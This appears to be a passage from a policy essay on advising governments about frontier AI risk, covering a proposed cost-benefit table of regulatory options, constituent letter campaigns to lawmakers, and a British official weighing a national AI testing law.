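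Disagreements about values need an honest broker, but few advisers on frontier AI have that job. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report avoid recommending policies, and the testing institutes focus on models. A small office could produce a table estimating what each of the main proposals, from incident reports to a ban, would cost and prevent under several assumptions about the danger. Officials who worry about needless rules and those who worry about late ones could then use the same table to see exactly where they disagree.

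Interests are the hardest cause of disagreement for any adviser to affect. Letters from constituents might do more than a better report, since they change the political consequences of a vote for a legislator. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. But legislators mostly learn from organized letters that some voters care, and industry groups can organize them too.

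Burnham accepts the warning but doubts that Britain can do much alone, so another briefing on the danger would add little. He could ask the AI Security Institute how much risk a British testing law would remove if the United States never adopted one, and ask his trade officials what the law would cost.
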